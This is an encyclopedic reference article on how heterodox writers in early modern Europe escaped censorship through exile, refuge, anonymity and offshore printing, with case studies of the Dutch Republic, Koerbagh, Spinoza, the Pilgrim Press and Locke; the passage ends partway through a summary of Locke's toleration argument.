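# Exile, refuge and offshore printing as havens for heterodox writers in early modern Europe

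## What forbidden writers faced, and what a haven had to provide

Between about 1550 and 1750, most European rulers upheld a single official church and punished people who attacked it, or the government, in print. Writers whose views fell outside what their rulers allowed still found ways to publish. Some sent manuscripts to printers in another country. Others left their names off the title page, moved to a state whose ruler would protect them, or sailed to a colony where they could make the laws themselves. Many did more than one of these. A few dates mark out the period:

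- 1598: Henri IV of France issues the Edict of Nantes, which grants limited toleration to the Huguenots, the French Calvinists.
- 1620: English Separatists, Puritans who had broken with the Church of England, found Plymouth in New England.
- 1681: Charles II of England grants the Quaker William Penn a charter for Pennsylvania.
- 1685: Louis XIV revokes the Edict of Nantes, and about 200,000 Huguenots leave France, on the estimate of Banks (2026), in *Inventing the Refugee Crisis*.
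- 1689: The English Parliament passes the Toleration Act, which lets most Protestant dissenters worship in their own congregations but leaves out Catholics and people who deny the Trinity.
- 1695: England's licensing law expires, and printers no longer need official approval before they print.

### How authorities controlled the press

Authorities controlled printing in two ways. Under preventive censorship, they required approval before a book was printed. Under repressive censorship, they banned a book after it was printed, seized the copies or punished the people who made it. According to EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, most states in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries practised preventive censorship, though several authorities competed to run it and had limited means of enforcing it.

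In 1538 Henry VIII forbade the unlicensed printing of religious and other books in England, in a proclamation that also covered imports (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538*). In 1557 Mary I chartered the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade, and from then on only guild members or people with a royal patent could lawfully print. The guild's own rules required members to get its wardens' licence for each title and enter the title in a register. Because Mary complained of heretical and seditious books in the charter's preamble, some historians see the charter as a bargain in which the Crown granted the monopoly and the guild policed the press. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, is sceptical, with good reason. Mary had to issue a further proclamation against heretical books the next year. Elizabeth I, a Protestant, then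 renewed the charter in almost the same words, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine, which suggests that the preamble mattered less to everyone than the monopoly did.

Approval by church or state officials was patchy at first. Elizabeth put an ecclesiastical commission in charge of it in 1559, but the bibliographer W. W. Greg, whose count Deazley cites, found only about fifty official licences among some 1,600 entries in the Stationers' register from 1557 to 1571. The historian Cyndia Clegg puts the share of entries with official licences at 3 per cent in the 1560s and 42 per cent in the 1580s.

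Elizabeth relied on proclamations and criminal statutes against the texts that alarmed her most. In 1579 John Stubbes wrote a pamphlet opposing her proposed marriage to the Catholic duke of Anjou. A jury refused to convict him and his publisher, William Page, so the Crown charged them under a statute from Mary's reign, and both men had their right hands cut off with a butcher's knife and a mallet on a stage at Westminster. Clayton (2022), in *Illicit Printing in Early Modern England, 1588-1637*, highlights the queen's stated complaint that Stubbes had invited the humblest readers to judge affairs of state. In 1581 Parliament made writing or printing seditious matter against her punishable by death.

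England's fullest system of press control came in 1637, when Star Chamber, a royal court, assigned different subjects to different licensers and threatened anyone who set up an unauthorised press with the pillory and a whipping through London. Parliament abolished the court in 1641, but Deazley (2008) explains in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* that the decree became the model for the Licensing Act of 1662.

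Under the 1662 law (*An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, British History Online), the owner of a work of theology took the manuscript to the Archbishop of Canterbury, the Bishop of London or one of their deputies. Law books went to the senior judges, and books on history or affairs of state to the secretaries of state. The licenser could ask for two copies and keep one to check for later changes. He certified that the text contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England or the government. The printer then entered the book in the Stationers' register and printed the licence at the front, together with his own name.

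The rest of the Act enforced these steps. It cut the number of master printers to twenty, apart from those of the king and the universities, and required every new press owner to give a £300 bond against unlicensed printing. The Company's officers, with a constable, could search the houses and shops of printers, booksellers, bookbinders and others in the trades the Act named at any hour if they had probable reason to suspect unlicensed work. Searching a peer's house, or the house of anyone outside those trades, required a special warrant from the king or a secretary of state. A first conviction barred a printer from the trade for three years, and a second for life. Judges could add fines, prison or corporal punishment short of death or maiming.

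This Act was in force from 1662 to 1679 and again from 1685 to 1695, when the House of Commons declined to renew it. The Commons' eighteen reasons, reproduced in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*, have little to do with liberty of thought. Members complained that the Stationers had a monopoly on the classical authors, that imported books could rot in the custom-house while the importer waited for an inspector, and that a blacksmith could be fined £5 for unknowingly forging ironwork for a press. Their last objection was to a clause that exempted one stationer, John Streater, from the whole Act. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, finds close parallels between these reasons and a memorandum that the philosopher John Locke had written the year before. Locke too had directed most of his anger at the Company.

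The first of the eighteen reasons was that the common law could punish seditious writers without the Act. England therefore ended preventive censorship in 1695 but kept the repressive kind. Barber argues in *Why don't those lazy priests answer the book?* that many people opposed the newly free press and lobbied hard to have books and authors prosecuted. As late as 1728, the newspaper publisher Nathaniel Mist fled to France to escape prosecution for libelling George II, according to an essay published by Gale.

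In France the Crown ran pre-publication censorship. Henri II established it with edicts of 1547 and 1551, which the online archive Primary Sources on Copyright treats as milestones, and the Edict of Moulins of 1566 required the royal chancellery's authorisation for every new book. This authorisation usually took the form of a royal privilege, which had begun as a temporary monopoly protecting a publisher against rival editions. After 1566 a publisher could get a privilege only if a censor had approved the text, so French booksellers had a financial motive as well as a legal duty to submit their books.

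Schapira's *Histoire de la censure et histoire du livre* describes French controls on books that grew ever more elaborate but failed overall. It quotes Diderot's joke that printers who heard a book had been condemned looked forward to another edition. Diderot was arguing on behalf of the book trade and may have exaggerated.

Rome claimed authority over Catholics everywhere. A papal bull of 1487 forbade publication without the Church's permission, and another of 1520 forbade anyone to print, distribute or read the works of Martin Luther. In 1559 Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of Forbidden Books, a list of authors and titles forbidden to Catholics, which later popes revised. Outside the Papal States, such orders were enforced only as far as the local ruler chose. The emperor Charles V strongly supported them. Bibliopolis' *Censorship*, a Dutch account of the book trade, describes how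 his proclamations required booksellers in the Netherlands to display an index of banned books in their shops and give their stock lists to officials, who burned what they confiscated.

It is hard to say how much all this suppressed. For England between 1603 and 1625, Deazley reports Clegg's estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of books prompted any effort to suppress them or punish their makers. That figure cannot include the books that cautious authors toned down or never wrote. It also combines harmless works with the religious and political ones that governments cared about.

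### Why a ban seldom held everywhere

A ban applied only where officials enforced it, and officials across Europe had different orders. After the Reformation neighbouring states upheld different churches, so the same catechism could be heresy in Paris and required reading in Geneva. Rival rulers had little reason to enforce each other's bans, and printers near a frontier could make money by supplying the other side. France, the Low Countries and England all outlawed Luther's works. Pettegree, in *Print and the Reformation*, describes how, a generation later, salesmen carried baskets of Calvinist books over the mountains from Geneva into France, while the German town of Emden printed for Protestants in the Netherlands. Books printed abroad also reached England. Clegg, whose figures Deazley gives, counts an average of 31 continental imprints a year in the five years before 1621 and 59 in 1621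 itself, when war in Bohemia had made English readers eager for foreign news. To curb such imports, the Licensing Act banned every English-language book from a foreign press, whatever its content, and routed other imports through London for inspection. A ban could fail even within one ruler's lands. In the 1560s the lord of Vianen, a small Netherlandish territory, personally protected heretical printers against the policy of Philip II.

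### Terms

A heterodox writer or work departs from the doctrine that the local church or ruler requires, so a Calvinist was heterodox in Paris but orthodox in Geneva. "Heretical" is narrower because it applies only to beliefs that a church has condemned as false, and a book could be heterodox for years before that happened. "Seditious" writing attacks the government.

Jurisdiction means the territory and people over which an authority can enforce its commands, and distance is a poor guide to its extent. According to Bibliopolis, the Antwerp printer Adriaen van Berghen fled to Holland after several convictions for heretical books and worked in a number of cities there. But Charles V ruled Holland as well as Antwerp, and Van Berghen was beheaded in The Hague in 1542. Legal claims can also be misleading. The Act of 1662 forbade Englishmen to print heretical or seditious books even "beyond the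 Seas", but English officers could do little about it until the offender or the book reached England.

Exile is living abroad because home is unsafe, usually with the hope of going back. Refuge is the protection that a host state gives to a displaced group. A man who hides in a foreign city under a false name, because the authorities would expel him if they identified him, is in exile but has no refuge. The word "refugee" acquired its collective sense late. Banks finds that the French Academy's dictionary of 1694 illustrated it only with individuals in search of safety, whereas Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, in the mid-eighteenth century, applied it to the French Protestants as a body, whose diaspora historians call "the Refuge".

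Offshore printing means printing a work in one ruler's territory for readers in another's, where it is forbidden. Like exile, it relies on foreign soil, but a writer could print abroad while living at home, or live abroad and publish nothing. Here, a "haven" is any place or arrangement that lets a forbidden work or its author escape the authority that forbids the work, so the term covers both exile and offshore printing.

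Connivance is an authority's choice not to enforce a prohibition that remains in law, whereas toleration changes the law. Pettegree describes an example from Caen in Normandy, where printers around 1561 reissued Genevan texts for the growing Calvinist congregations. Buyers could recognise the books by their typefaces, but the printers left off their names, so the magistrates could ignore the books and later deny having known about them. Catholic control soon returned to the town. Connivance is easy to grant, because nobody has to vote for it, and just as easy to withdraw. Magistrates in the Dutch Republic practised it for generations while keeping their own bans in law.

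### Four conditions of a haven

A haven works when the writer is safe, the means to publish exist, the local authorities don't interfere, and the work can get back to its readers. This test is the reference's own, and no historian named here uses it.

To reach readers at home, an exiled writer needed a haven that offered personal safety, a press, authorities who would let it print his work, and a way to smuggle the books back. A schoolmaster who carried a treatise against the Mass from a Catholic kingdom to a Protestant port, for example, could fail if any one of these was missing. The town council might hand him over to his king, who would imprison him whatever happened to the manuscript. If he was safe, the port might have no press, and the treatise would go unprinted. If there was a press, the council might let him stay but seize the edition after a complaint from the king's ambassador.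 Even if the council did nothing, customs officers might search every cart at the frontier, so that only his fellow exiles ever saw the book.

Of those who fled, only people who wanted readers at home needed all of this. A family that wanted only to worship in its own way could do without a press or a smuggling route, provided that the local magistrates left it in peace. If an author stayed at home and printed abroad, his book could satisfy the other three conditions, but he remained within reach of his own king's officers, so his safety depended on nobody learning his name.

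## Printing abroad: the Dutch Republic and its limits

In the middle of the sixteenth century, Protestants in the Netherlands relied heavily on foreign presses. Printing at home could be fatal, as it was for Adriaen van Berghen, who was beheaded in The Hague in 1542. Emden was safer. It lay across the Ems estuary from Groningen, in a small German county with its own ruler. Printers who had fled the Netherlands opened shops there in the 1550s, some after a few years in London. The Bible that most Dutch Calvinists used until 1637 was published in Emden in 1562.

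By the early seventeenth century the flow of books had reversed, and printers in the Dutch Republic were supplying forbidden books to readers in England, Scotland and France. The northern provinces had formed the Republic after rebelling against Philip II, and Hoftijzer, in *The Dutch Republic, Centre of the European Book Trade*, dates its official foundation to 1588. Foreigners such as John Locke and Pierre Bayle later published there. But the new state had not legalised heresy or sedition. It privileged the Calvinist Dutch Reformed Church and issued its own bans.

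### Why the authorities left room

Seven provinces shared power in the Republic. Their common assembly, the States General, ran foreign policy and war. The provinces kept most other business for themselves, and each had its own assembly, the provincial States. In Holland, the richest province, the towns dominated, and Amsterdam at times acted almost as an independent city state.

A printer in one of these towns could usually start work without asking permission, and no Dutch official did the job of the English licensers of 1662. There were rules on paper, however. In December 1581 William of Orange, the leader of the revolt, ordered that every publication state its place and year, its printer, and its author or translator. From 1585 the Reformed Church had inspectors who checked religious tracts before printing. IISG's *1600-1700*, an essay from a social history institute in Amsterdam, counts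 the edict as preventive censorship but adds that the authorities hardly ever exercised it. Bibliopolis also says that preventive censorship existed, chiefly because members of the Reformed Church were in principle supposed to submit their manuscripts. Van Eijnatten, in *Between Practice and Principle*, says the Republic never imposed it. The disagreement is mostly about what to call a rule that few people obeyed.

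Unlike a French publisher, a Dutch one did not need a privilege. In the Republic a privilege was an optional, temporary monopoly, and few publishers sought one. Hylkema (2024), in *‘Goet, Origineel, ende Autentijcq’*, cites the historian Simon Groenveld's count of 534 privileges from the States General and 572 from the States of Holland between 1572 and 1700, when Dutch printers produced more than 100,000 books. At most, about 1 per cent of books had one. Applications were expensive, and some printers objected to privileges on principle. Jan Jansz Deutel, a Mennonite and therefore a pacifist, explained in 1646 that he would not ask the government for a privilege, which he saw as an aggressive weapon, to protect a book he already regarded as his.

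The authorities had more control over newspapers, because they could attach conditions to a newspaper's privilege and forbid publication if the owner broke them. Bibliopolis notes that owners got round this more than once by printing under another name or in another town.

The States General, the provincial States, the provincial courts and the towns all banned books after publication, usually because somebody had complained. According to Van Eijnatten, the complaints came from city magistrates, the Prince of Orange, the synods of the Reformed Church and its French-speaking sister church, and the ambassadors of France, England, Spain, Denmark and Prussia.

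A complaint could then stall at several stages. If a synod objected to a book denying the Trinity, for example, the States of Holland might promise to deal with it and then let the matter drift, a tactic that van Eijnatten finds secular governments using throughout the Republic. If the States did issue a ban, they needed the towns to carry it out, and town magistrates could dispute their jurisdiction or ignore the order. If the magistrates chose to act, their officers could seize the stock and burn it in public. Courts usually fined convicted printers and authors, sometimes banished them and, less often, had them tortured or physically punished.

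The towns defied the States General even over the Bible translation it had sponsored. In 1635 Machteld, the widow of its official printer Hillebrant van Wouw, obtained a fifteen-year monopoly on printing the new translation, which infuriated other publishers. In 1639 the States General publicly warned that people were copying the Bible without her consent, despite penalties that included prison and a heavy fine. The copying continued, and Hoftijzer points out that their own town governments supported the pirates. If the States General could not protect the most important book it ever sponsored, it had little chance of suppressing an anonymous pamphlet in a town that wanted to keep its printers busy.

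Magistrates often wanted to keep printers busy. The Amsterdam publisher Willem Jansz Blaeu, famous for his maps and atlases, also mass-produced Catholic church books for Dutch Catholics and for export. The city's Reformed church council complained repeatedly, but the magistrates left him alone because the work profited both him and the city. At other times magistrates tolerated a book because they agreed with it, particularly if it attacked a rival faction. Even a strict magistrate would have struggled to inspect so many print shops.

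Foreign diplomats found this hard to believe. When they complained about an offensive pamphlet or newspaper article, Dutch officials advised them not to make a fuss, which would only attract readers.

Officials were much stricter when they thought public order was at risk. Hoftijzer identifies serious attempts to control the press in 1618–1619, when Prince Maurice seized power during a religious quarrel; in 1650, when his nephew William II marched on Amsterdam; and in 1672, when France invaded. Pamphlet production surged in those same years, so these attempts came when the press was hardest to control.

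Dutch writers rarely defended press freedom on principle. Van Eijnatten reports that no early modern Dutch author appears to have quoted *Areopagitica*, John Milton's attack on licensing. An earlier historian, H. A. Enno van Gelder, thought the authorities enforced their bans so seldom that nobody needed a theory of press freedom. Van Eijnatten doubts that many writers wanted one, because almost everyone accepted that a government should stop books that preached atheism or incited rebellion. They argued only over where to draw the line. Dutch printers therefore relied on the authorities' connivance rather than a legal right.

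### How large the trade was

The Short-Title Catalogue Netherlands, the national catalogue of early Dutch books, lists about 70,000 items from the seventeenth century. Hoftijzer, using a slightly smaller total, credits Amsterdam with about 22,000 of them. But the catalogue leaves out several kinds of print and mostly covers Dutch libraries. *What was published in the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic?* (Pettegree and der Weduwen, 2018) estimates that Dutch presses produced at least 357,500 editions, about five times the catalogue's total.

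| Group | Editions | Largest items |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the catalogue | 70,000 | |
| Kinds of print that it excludes | 178,000 | 95,000 broadsheet ordinances and municipal forms; 42,500 newspaper issues |
| Other surviving works that it lacks | 23,500 | 15,000 books in libraries it does not cover; 5,000 academic dissertations |
| Lost works | 86,000 | 55,000 academic dissertations; 17,000 tax forms |
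| Total | 357,500 | |

Pettegree and der Weduwen used different methods to count lost newspapers and lost books. Newspapers were fairly easy because most were numbered, so if issue fifteen survives, it is safe to assume that the publisher also issued the first fourteen. For books, they turned to advertisements. Dutch publishers advertised 1,231 titles in newspapers between 1621 and 1650, and they could match only 800 to a surviving edition, which left 35 per cent unaccounted for. In a set of trade catalogues from 1639 to 1651, 37 per cent of the 2,333 titles were unknown.

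Estimating the number of ordinances required more guesswork. Leiden was already publishing 30 or 40 a year in the 1590s, and the archive of the Plantin press in Antwerp indicates how many a large city might issue. Pettegree and der Weduwen used these places to estimate annual rates for others, then added up the results over a century. They checked the total against what towns paid their official printers. In 1659, for example, Amsterdam paid its printer 1,843 guilders for ordinances and forms, enough for more than 52,000 sheets.

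The estimate for dissertations is the least certain of the large ones. Leiden University recorded more than 21,000 student enrolments up to 1650, and Pettegree and der Weduwen suppose that students there defended about as many sets of printed theses. Only about 4,000 sets are known to survive. Some students certainly defended several, but that is weak evidence for an average of about one per enrolment.

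Even if the total is right, it is better evidence of how printers earned their living than of how much dissent they printed. Of the 287,500 editions added to the catalogue, only about 29,000 are ordinary books, including almanacs and lost devotional bestsellers. Most of the rest are ordinances, tax forms, dissertations and newspapers. Forbidden books may well be missing, since printers were unlikely to advertise them.

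The estimate also indicates that exports were only part of the Dutch book trade. Dutch publishers did depend on exports in some lines. They printed Bibles in most European languages, and around 1650 the Elzeviers, a firm with branches in Leiden and Amsterdam, flooded Paris with cheap, well-made reprints of French authors. But much of the routine work came from Dutch town councils, universities and taxpayers. This probably helped heterodox writers indirectly, by keeping presses, type and trained workmen in business in towns all over the country.

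### Counting the bans

Van Eijnatten reports that the historian Ingrid Weekhout counted 263 books forbidden between 1581 and 1700, about two a year. She drew on the proclamations of the States General and of three bodies in Holland: the States, their standing committee and the Court. Her count therefore leaves out the other provinces' bans and those that towns issued on their own authority.

The 263 bans amount to less than 0.4 per cent of the 70,000 items in the national catalogue. The larger estimate would give a much smaller proportion, but it includes items such as tax forms that were unlikely to be banned, so the catalogue is a fairer basis for comparison. Either percentage is a poor measure of freedom, because licensers who reject dangerous manuscripts before printing leave fewer books to ban. Clegg's estimate for early seventeenth-century England was also below 1 per cent, although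 English printers needed approval in advance.

In a second count, the historian Ton Jongenelen found 254 titles outlawed in Amsterdam alone between 1747 and 1794, and suggests that Dutch censorship grew stronger in the later eighteenth century. That may be true, but the two totals cannot settle the matter, because a study of one city's decisions will also find bans that a study of national and provincial proclamations would miss.

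Dutch authorities banned works by Spinoza, Hobbes and Machiavelli, along with songs, engravings, sermons and almanacs. They were especially hard on the Socinians, who offended both Calvinists and Catholics by denying the Trinity and the divinity of Christ. According to Bibliopolis, the bans must have led some authors to censor themselves.

### False imprints

The edict of 1581 required printers to identify themselves, so those who wanted to stay hidden had to leave the details out or, as many did, make them up. The most famous invented publisher was Pierre Marteau of Cologne, whose name was used by several firms, including the Elzeviers. Blaeu published a Socinian text in Amsterdam but gave the place as "Eleutheropolis", Greek for "free town". Printers also made their work harder to identify by putting false years on title pages and using worn-out type.

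The false Cologne imprint did not have to be very convincing. Informed readers and magistrates could guess that a Marteau book came from Holland, but the title page gave a magistrate an excuse for doing nothing. He could tell an angry ambassador that the book was from Cologne, where he had no authority. If he did investigate, he would first have to prove who had printed it.

False imprints also had commercial uses. In the late seventeenth century, the Jewish printer Joseph Athias and the Catholic widow Susanna Schippers, partners in Amsterdam, produced English Bibles in enormous numbers. Athias boasted that he had supplied every milkmaid and cowboy in England. The Bibles' title pages carried the names of the king's printers in London, both long dead, because English law gave the royal printers a monopoly.

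Hylkema's work on pirated books suggests that Dutch printers hid their names when they feared the law. Copying a book that had no privilege was legal, and pirates often signed such copies. Joost Hartgers, who reprinted the travel journal that Deutel had declined to protect, even printed the location of his shop, next to Amsterdam's town hall. Pirates of privileged books usually copied the original printer's name or used a false one, so they clearly thought enforcement was possible, even if it was unlikely. Printers who invented a Cologne address for a heretical book must have thought so too, or they would hardly have taken the trouble.

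### Koerbagh and Spinoza

Two Amsterdam-born writers tested the limits of what a Dutch author could publish at home. Adriaan Koerbagh, a lawyer and physician, published *A Flower Garden of All Sorts of Delights* under his own name in 1668. In this dictionary he explained foreign and technical words in plain Dutch, and he used many of the definitions to mock church teaching. Under "Bible" he remarked that the word was only Greek for "book", so it could just as well refer to the tales of Reynard the Fox.

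Koerbagh then sent a printer in Utrecht a second book, also in Dutch, that argued openly against the Trinity. The printer took fright partway through, and the sheets reached the authorities. Koerbagh fled to Culemborg, a small county outside Holland's jurisdiction, but later moved to Leiden, where officers arrested him and sent him back to Amsterdam. The magistrates sentenced him in 1668 to ten years in prison for spreading Socinian and Spinozist ideas, and he died there in 1669.

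IISG treats Koerbagh's case as a well-known exception in a country where almost anything could be printed. Sentences like his were indeed rare, but even one could frighten many people who never appeared in court. Koerbagh's own printer had given up before any judge became involved.

Benedict de Spinoza, a friend of Koerbagh's, published his *Theological-Political Treatise* in 1670. He argued that people should study the Bible as a work by human authors, that miracles in the usual sense were impossible, and that a state should let its citizens think and say what they like. These claims were at least as threatening to the church as Koerbagh's. But Spinoza wrote in Latin, left his name off the book and had it printed in Amsterdam with a title page naming a fictitious publisher in Hamburg. Church councils began to complain within months. The Court of Holland banned the book in July 1674, together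 with Hobbes's *Leviathan*. By then an edition was circulating under false titles, including one that presented it as the works of a Spanish surgeon. Nobody arrested Spinoza, who died in The Hague in 1677.

The difference in language probably mattered most, and Spinoza thought so too. In February 1671 he heard that someone was planning to print a Dutch translation of the *Treatise*, and he asked his friend Jarig Jelles to stop it because he was sure it would lead to a ban. No Dutch edition appeared until 1693. The Latin edition was banned in 1674, but its language seems to have protected it for four years.

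Language is hard to separate from audience. A Latin book went to scholars and clergymen across Europe, many of whom would read it to refute it. Koerbagh wrote for Dutch people who had never studied Latin, and he said that the learned used foreign words to keep such people ignorant. Rulers elsewhere also distinguished between learned and ordinary readers, as Elizabeth I had in her complaint against Stubbes.

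Anonymity probably protected Spinoza less, at least as a way of keeping his authorship secret, since well-informed readers soon knew he was the author. But this was only rumour, so magistrates who preferred to avoid a trial could say they had no proof. They could not say this about Koerbagh, who had put his name on his title page.

Two cases are too few to weigh these factors precisely, and other factors also mattered. Koerbagh attacked the Trinity directly, and the authorities were most severe with Socinian writing. He was also unlucky in his printer, whereas Spinoza's publisher, Jan Rieuwertsz, had long experience of heterodox books and kept his nerve. The timing of the ban may have mattered too. It came two years after the crisis of 1672 brought William III to power as stadholder, or provincial governor, and van Eijnatten notes that dominant stadholders like him could sway censorship trials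 in either direction.

Spinoza, the country's most famous heterodox philosopher, was safe partly because he was careful. In 1675 he went to Amsterdam to have his main work, the *Ethics*, printed. A rumour spread that he was about to publish a book proving there was no God, and some theologians complained to the Prince and the magistrates. He put the manuscript away, and his friends published it after his death two years later.

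### The Pilgrim Press at Leiden

Foreign exiles faced a different risk. Dutch magistrates seldom cared what English exiles printed about English bishops, but the King of England did, and his ambassador at The Hague could press the Dutch authorities to act.

In February 1609 the Leiden city council agreed to let a congregation of English Separatists settle there under their pastor, John Robinson. Museum De Lakenhal's *images and credit lines pilgrims* explains that the agreement mentioned a hundred people but probably left out the children. Some of them sailed to Plymouth in 1620. William Brewster, one of the congregation's leaders, had served Elizabeth I's secretary of state and now taught languages to foreign students. From 1617 he published English religious books with the support of Thomas Brewer, a wealthy Englishman enrolled at the university. Edward Winslow, who had trained as a printer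 in London, probably helped with the work, according to Pilgrim Hall Museum's *The Pilgrim Press*.

The business was small. The bibliography in *The Pilgrim Press* (den Hollander, 1987) lists 21 books. Some were harmless in Leiden, such as an exposition of the Ten Commandments by the English Puritans John Dod and Robert Cleaver. But the English ambassador, Dudley Carleton, concluded that the partners had kept no open shop and had mainly printed forbidden books "to be vented underhand in his majesty's kingdom".

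Brewster and his fellow exiles in Leiden may not have owned a press. When officers searched his house, they found type in the garret but no press. In a master's thesis that quotes Carleton's letters, *Re-evaluating the Pilgrims as an insular group in Leiden, 1609-1620*, Nockels (2020) thinks it likely that Dutch printers did the presswork, although other historians have taken the type as a sign that the exiles also had a press. Breugelmans and Dijstelberge (2009) subtitled *The Pilgrim Press* "a press that did not print". Some of the books carry an ornament of a small bear, which collectors associate with Brewster, but several Dutch printers used the same design, so it cannot show who printed them. If local shops did the presswork, an exile in Leiden could publish against his king without owning a press, as long as he had type and a few printers willing to help.

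Two books by David Calderwood, a Scottish minister, caused trouble in 1619. James VI of Scotland and I of England wanted the Scottish church to have bishops and to worship more as the English did. In 1618 he had pressed its general assembly, meeting at Perth, to accept new ceremonies that included kneeling at communion. Calderwood's *Perth Assembly* attacked the decision and how the king had obtained it. Smugglers took the book across the North Sea in wine barrels with false bottoms, and it reached Scottish readers within a year of the meeting.

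This was a bad time to offend James, because the Republic's truce with Spain was due to expire in 1621 and it wanted English goodwill. It was also in the middle of its own crisis of 1618–1619. In 1618 the States General had issued a new decree against seditious publications, which required the names of authors and translators and the place of printing. *Perth Assembly* named neither its author nor its printer, so it broke Dutch law regardless of the authorities' views on kneeling.

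Suspicion first fell on Richard Schilders, a printer in Middelburg. By 22 July Carleton was naming Brewster, whom he called a Brownist (a common term for Separatists). He believed Brewster had just left for London. On 10 September Carleton heard that the Leiden authorities had caught Brewster. Two days later one of his informants had to withdraw the claim and blamed the town's bailiff, "a dull drunken fellow" who had arrested the wrong man. Officers did seize and seal the type.

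It is uncertain whether the authorities ever held Brewster. Pilgrim Hall Museum says only that he went into hiding. Nockels cites a city record of 19 September as evidence that he was detained briefly, and says his students helped him escape from the university prison. He also quotes the historian Jeremy Bangs, who is almost certain that the Leiden government let Brewster go. This would fit the habits of Dutch magistrates, but it is an inference from his escape. Brewster spent the following months under assumed names and sailed to America in 1620.

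Brewer's case is better documented. He was a member of the university, so the ordinary courts had no jurisdiction over him, and Carleton could not simply put him on a ship to England. He also belonged to Leiden's English Reformed Church, which had close ties to the Dutch church, and Nockels argues that this membership helped to protect him. Brewer eventually agreed to go to England for questioning at the Crown's expense, and was back in the Netherlands within three months. The Leiden authorities therefore gave Carleton the search, the type and a voluntary witness, but not a prisoner whom James could punish.

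The seizure stopped the publishing, but it came too late to affect *Perth Assembly*, since the copies had already left the country.

### How well the Republic served as a haven

On the four conditions set out earlier, the cases look like this:

| Condition | Spinoza's *Treatise* | Koerbagh | Pilgrim Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is safe | Yes, until his death in 1677 | No: he died in prison | Partly: Brewer returned, Brewster hid |
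| The means to publish exist | Yes | Yes, until his printer took fright | Yes, until officers seized the type |
| The local authorities hold back | For four years | No | For about two years |
| The work reaches its readers | Yes in Latin; not in Dutch until 1693 | The first book, briefly | Yes |

The Republic's greatest strength was its resources for publishing. Borrowing was cheap, at about 5 per cent, and several generations of refugees had brought skills and equipment from Antwerp and elsewhere. But it depended on south-western France for much of its paper. When those imports stopped at the end of the seventeenth century, Dutch publishers faced a serious shortage until new Dutch mills made up the difference.

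The Dutch Republic was also good at getting books to foreign readers. Dutch booksellers went to the fairs at Frankfurt and Leipzig twice a year, and some firms had agents or branches in cities such as Paris, Copenhagen and Danzig. They knew the smuggling routes because they used them for pirated books. A forbidden tract could travel with ordinary books, although any shipment might fail to arrive. In 1637 a ship carrying an edition of the Swedish Bible from Leiden sank, and every copy was lost.

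The other two conditions were much less secure, since both depended on what officials wanted at the time. A foreigner was fairly safe as long as his own ruler did not press the matter and the Republic did not need that ruler's help. A Dutch writer had no ambassador to fear, but the Republic was not a haven for him because he was within reach of the authorities he had offended. Koerbagh, for example, might have been safer writing from Emden.

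The Dutch advantage did not last. Hoftijzer argues that the Dutch book trade had prospered partly because war and economic decline had weakened its competitors. As France, England and the German states recovered, the Dutch trade began to stagnate, and by the middle of the eighteenth century Swiss printers were competing to supply France with the books its censors refused.

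## Publishing without a name: Locke and Bayle

John Locke and Pierre Bayle wrote two of the best-known early defences of religious toleration while they were exiles in the Dutch Republic. Locke drafted his in Amsterdam late in 1685, and Bayle, who lived in Rotterdam, published his in 1686. Dutch magistrates seldom punished authors, but both men had reasons to be careful, and neither put his name on his book. James II of England wanted the Dutch to hand Locke over. Bayle's brother had died in a French prison because of an earlier book Bayle had written, and a colleague of Bayle's in Rotterdam, a Calvinist theologian, thought that rulers should suppress heresy.

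### Whom each disguise deceives

An anonymous book leaves out the author's name, and a pseudonymous one gives an invented name.

Readers of an anonymous book can see that the author is hiding, and curious ones start guessing at once. Officials may still lack proof, as they could claim in Spinoza's case, and friends and colleagues who have guessed who wrote it can pretend they haven't. A pseudonym can also deceive ordinary readers, because those who believe in the invented writer have no reason to look for the real one.

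A false imprint, like the Cologne address on many Dutch books, mainly protects the printer. It also helps the author indirectly, because the printer often knows who wrote the book, and a false address makes it harder for officers to find and search his shop.

### Locke in hiding

Locke, an Oxford scholar with medical training, entered the circle of the future Earl of Shaftesbury after supervising a successful operation on him. Vernon's *Locke on Toleration* describes how this circle turned against Charles II, partly over his Catholic leanings and partly because it wanted toleration for Protestant dissenters. In 1683 the government uncovered the Rye House Plot, a plan to kill the king, and began executing suspects. One was the republican Algernon Sidney, whose prosecutors used his unpublished manuscript on government as evidence of treason. Locke, who had political manuscripts of his own,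 left for the Dutch Republic that year.

Locke's Oxford college, Christ Church, expelled him in his absence in 1684, according to Liberty Fund's *Chronology of John Locke's Life*. The government suspected him of writing pamphlets against it from Holland, which he denied. Other people's anonymous writing could therefore hurt Locke, since officials could attribute an unsigned libel to any of their enemies.

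In 1685 Charles died, and his Catholic brother became James II. The Duke of Monmouth, an illegitimate son of Charles, prepared a rebellion from the Republic. In May the English envoy at The Hague gave the States General a list of more than eighty exiles, including Locke, whom James wanted sent home. Locke hid in the Amsterdam house of a physician, Egbertus Veen, and called himself Dr van der Linden. Nobody handed him over, and Monmouth's rebellion collapsed that summer.

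Locke's friends in Amsterdam included Philip van Limborch, a Remonstrant theologian. The Remonstrants were Dutch Protestants who had broken with strict Calvinism and thought that Christianity required belief in only a few doctrines. Soon after Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in October 1685, Locke wrote his *Epistola de Tolerantia* in Latin, as a letter to Limborch.

More than three years passed before anyone printed the manuscript. While James's agents were looking for him, Locke lived under a false name and kept the work private. Limborch had it printed at Gouda in the spring of 1689, after Locke had gone home. The imprint named the real printer, but the author appeared only as P.A.P.O.I.L.A., the initials of the Latin for "friend of peace, hater of persecution, John Locke, Englishman". Few readers could have worked that out. Limborch told Locke that people in Holland credited the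 book to some Remonstrant, and in another letter he pretended that neither of them knew who had written it.

### What Locke argued

Locke had not always favoured toleration. In two tracts written between 1660 and 1662, he had argued that a ruler could impose a uniform style of worship for the sake of order. By 1667 he had changed his mind, and by 1685 he thought that enforced uniformity caused the very disorder it was supposed to prevent. The main argument of the *Letter*, as Goldie (2010) sets it out in *Locke on Religious Toleration*, comes down to a few premises:

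1. People set up governments to protect life, liberty and property. They form churches, which are voluntary associations, to worship God and save their souls.
2. Nobody could rationally let a ruler choose his religion for him, since the ruler might choose one that his conscience rejected.
3. Force can make people attend a church or sign a creed, but it cannot make them believe.
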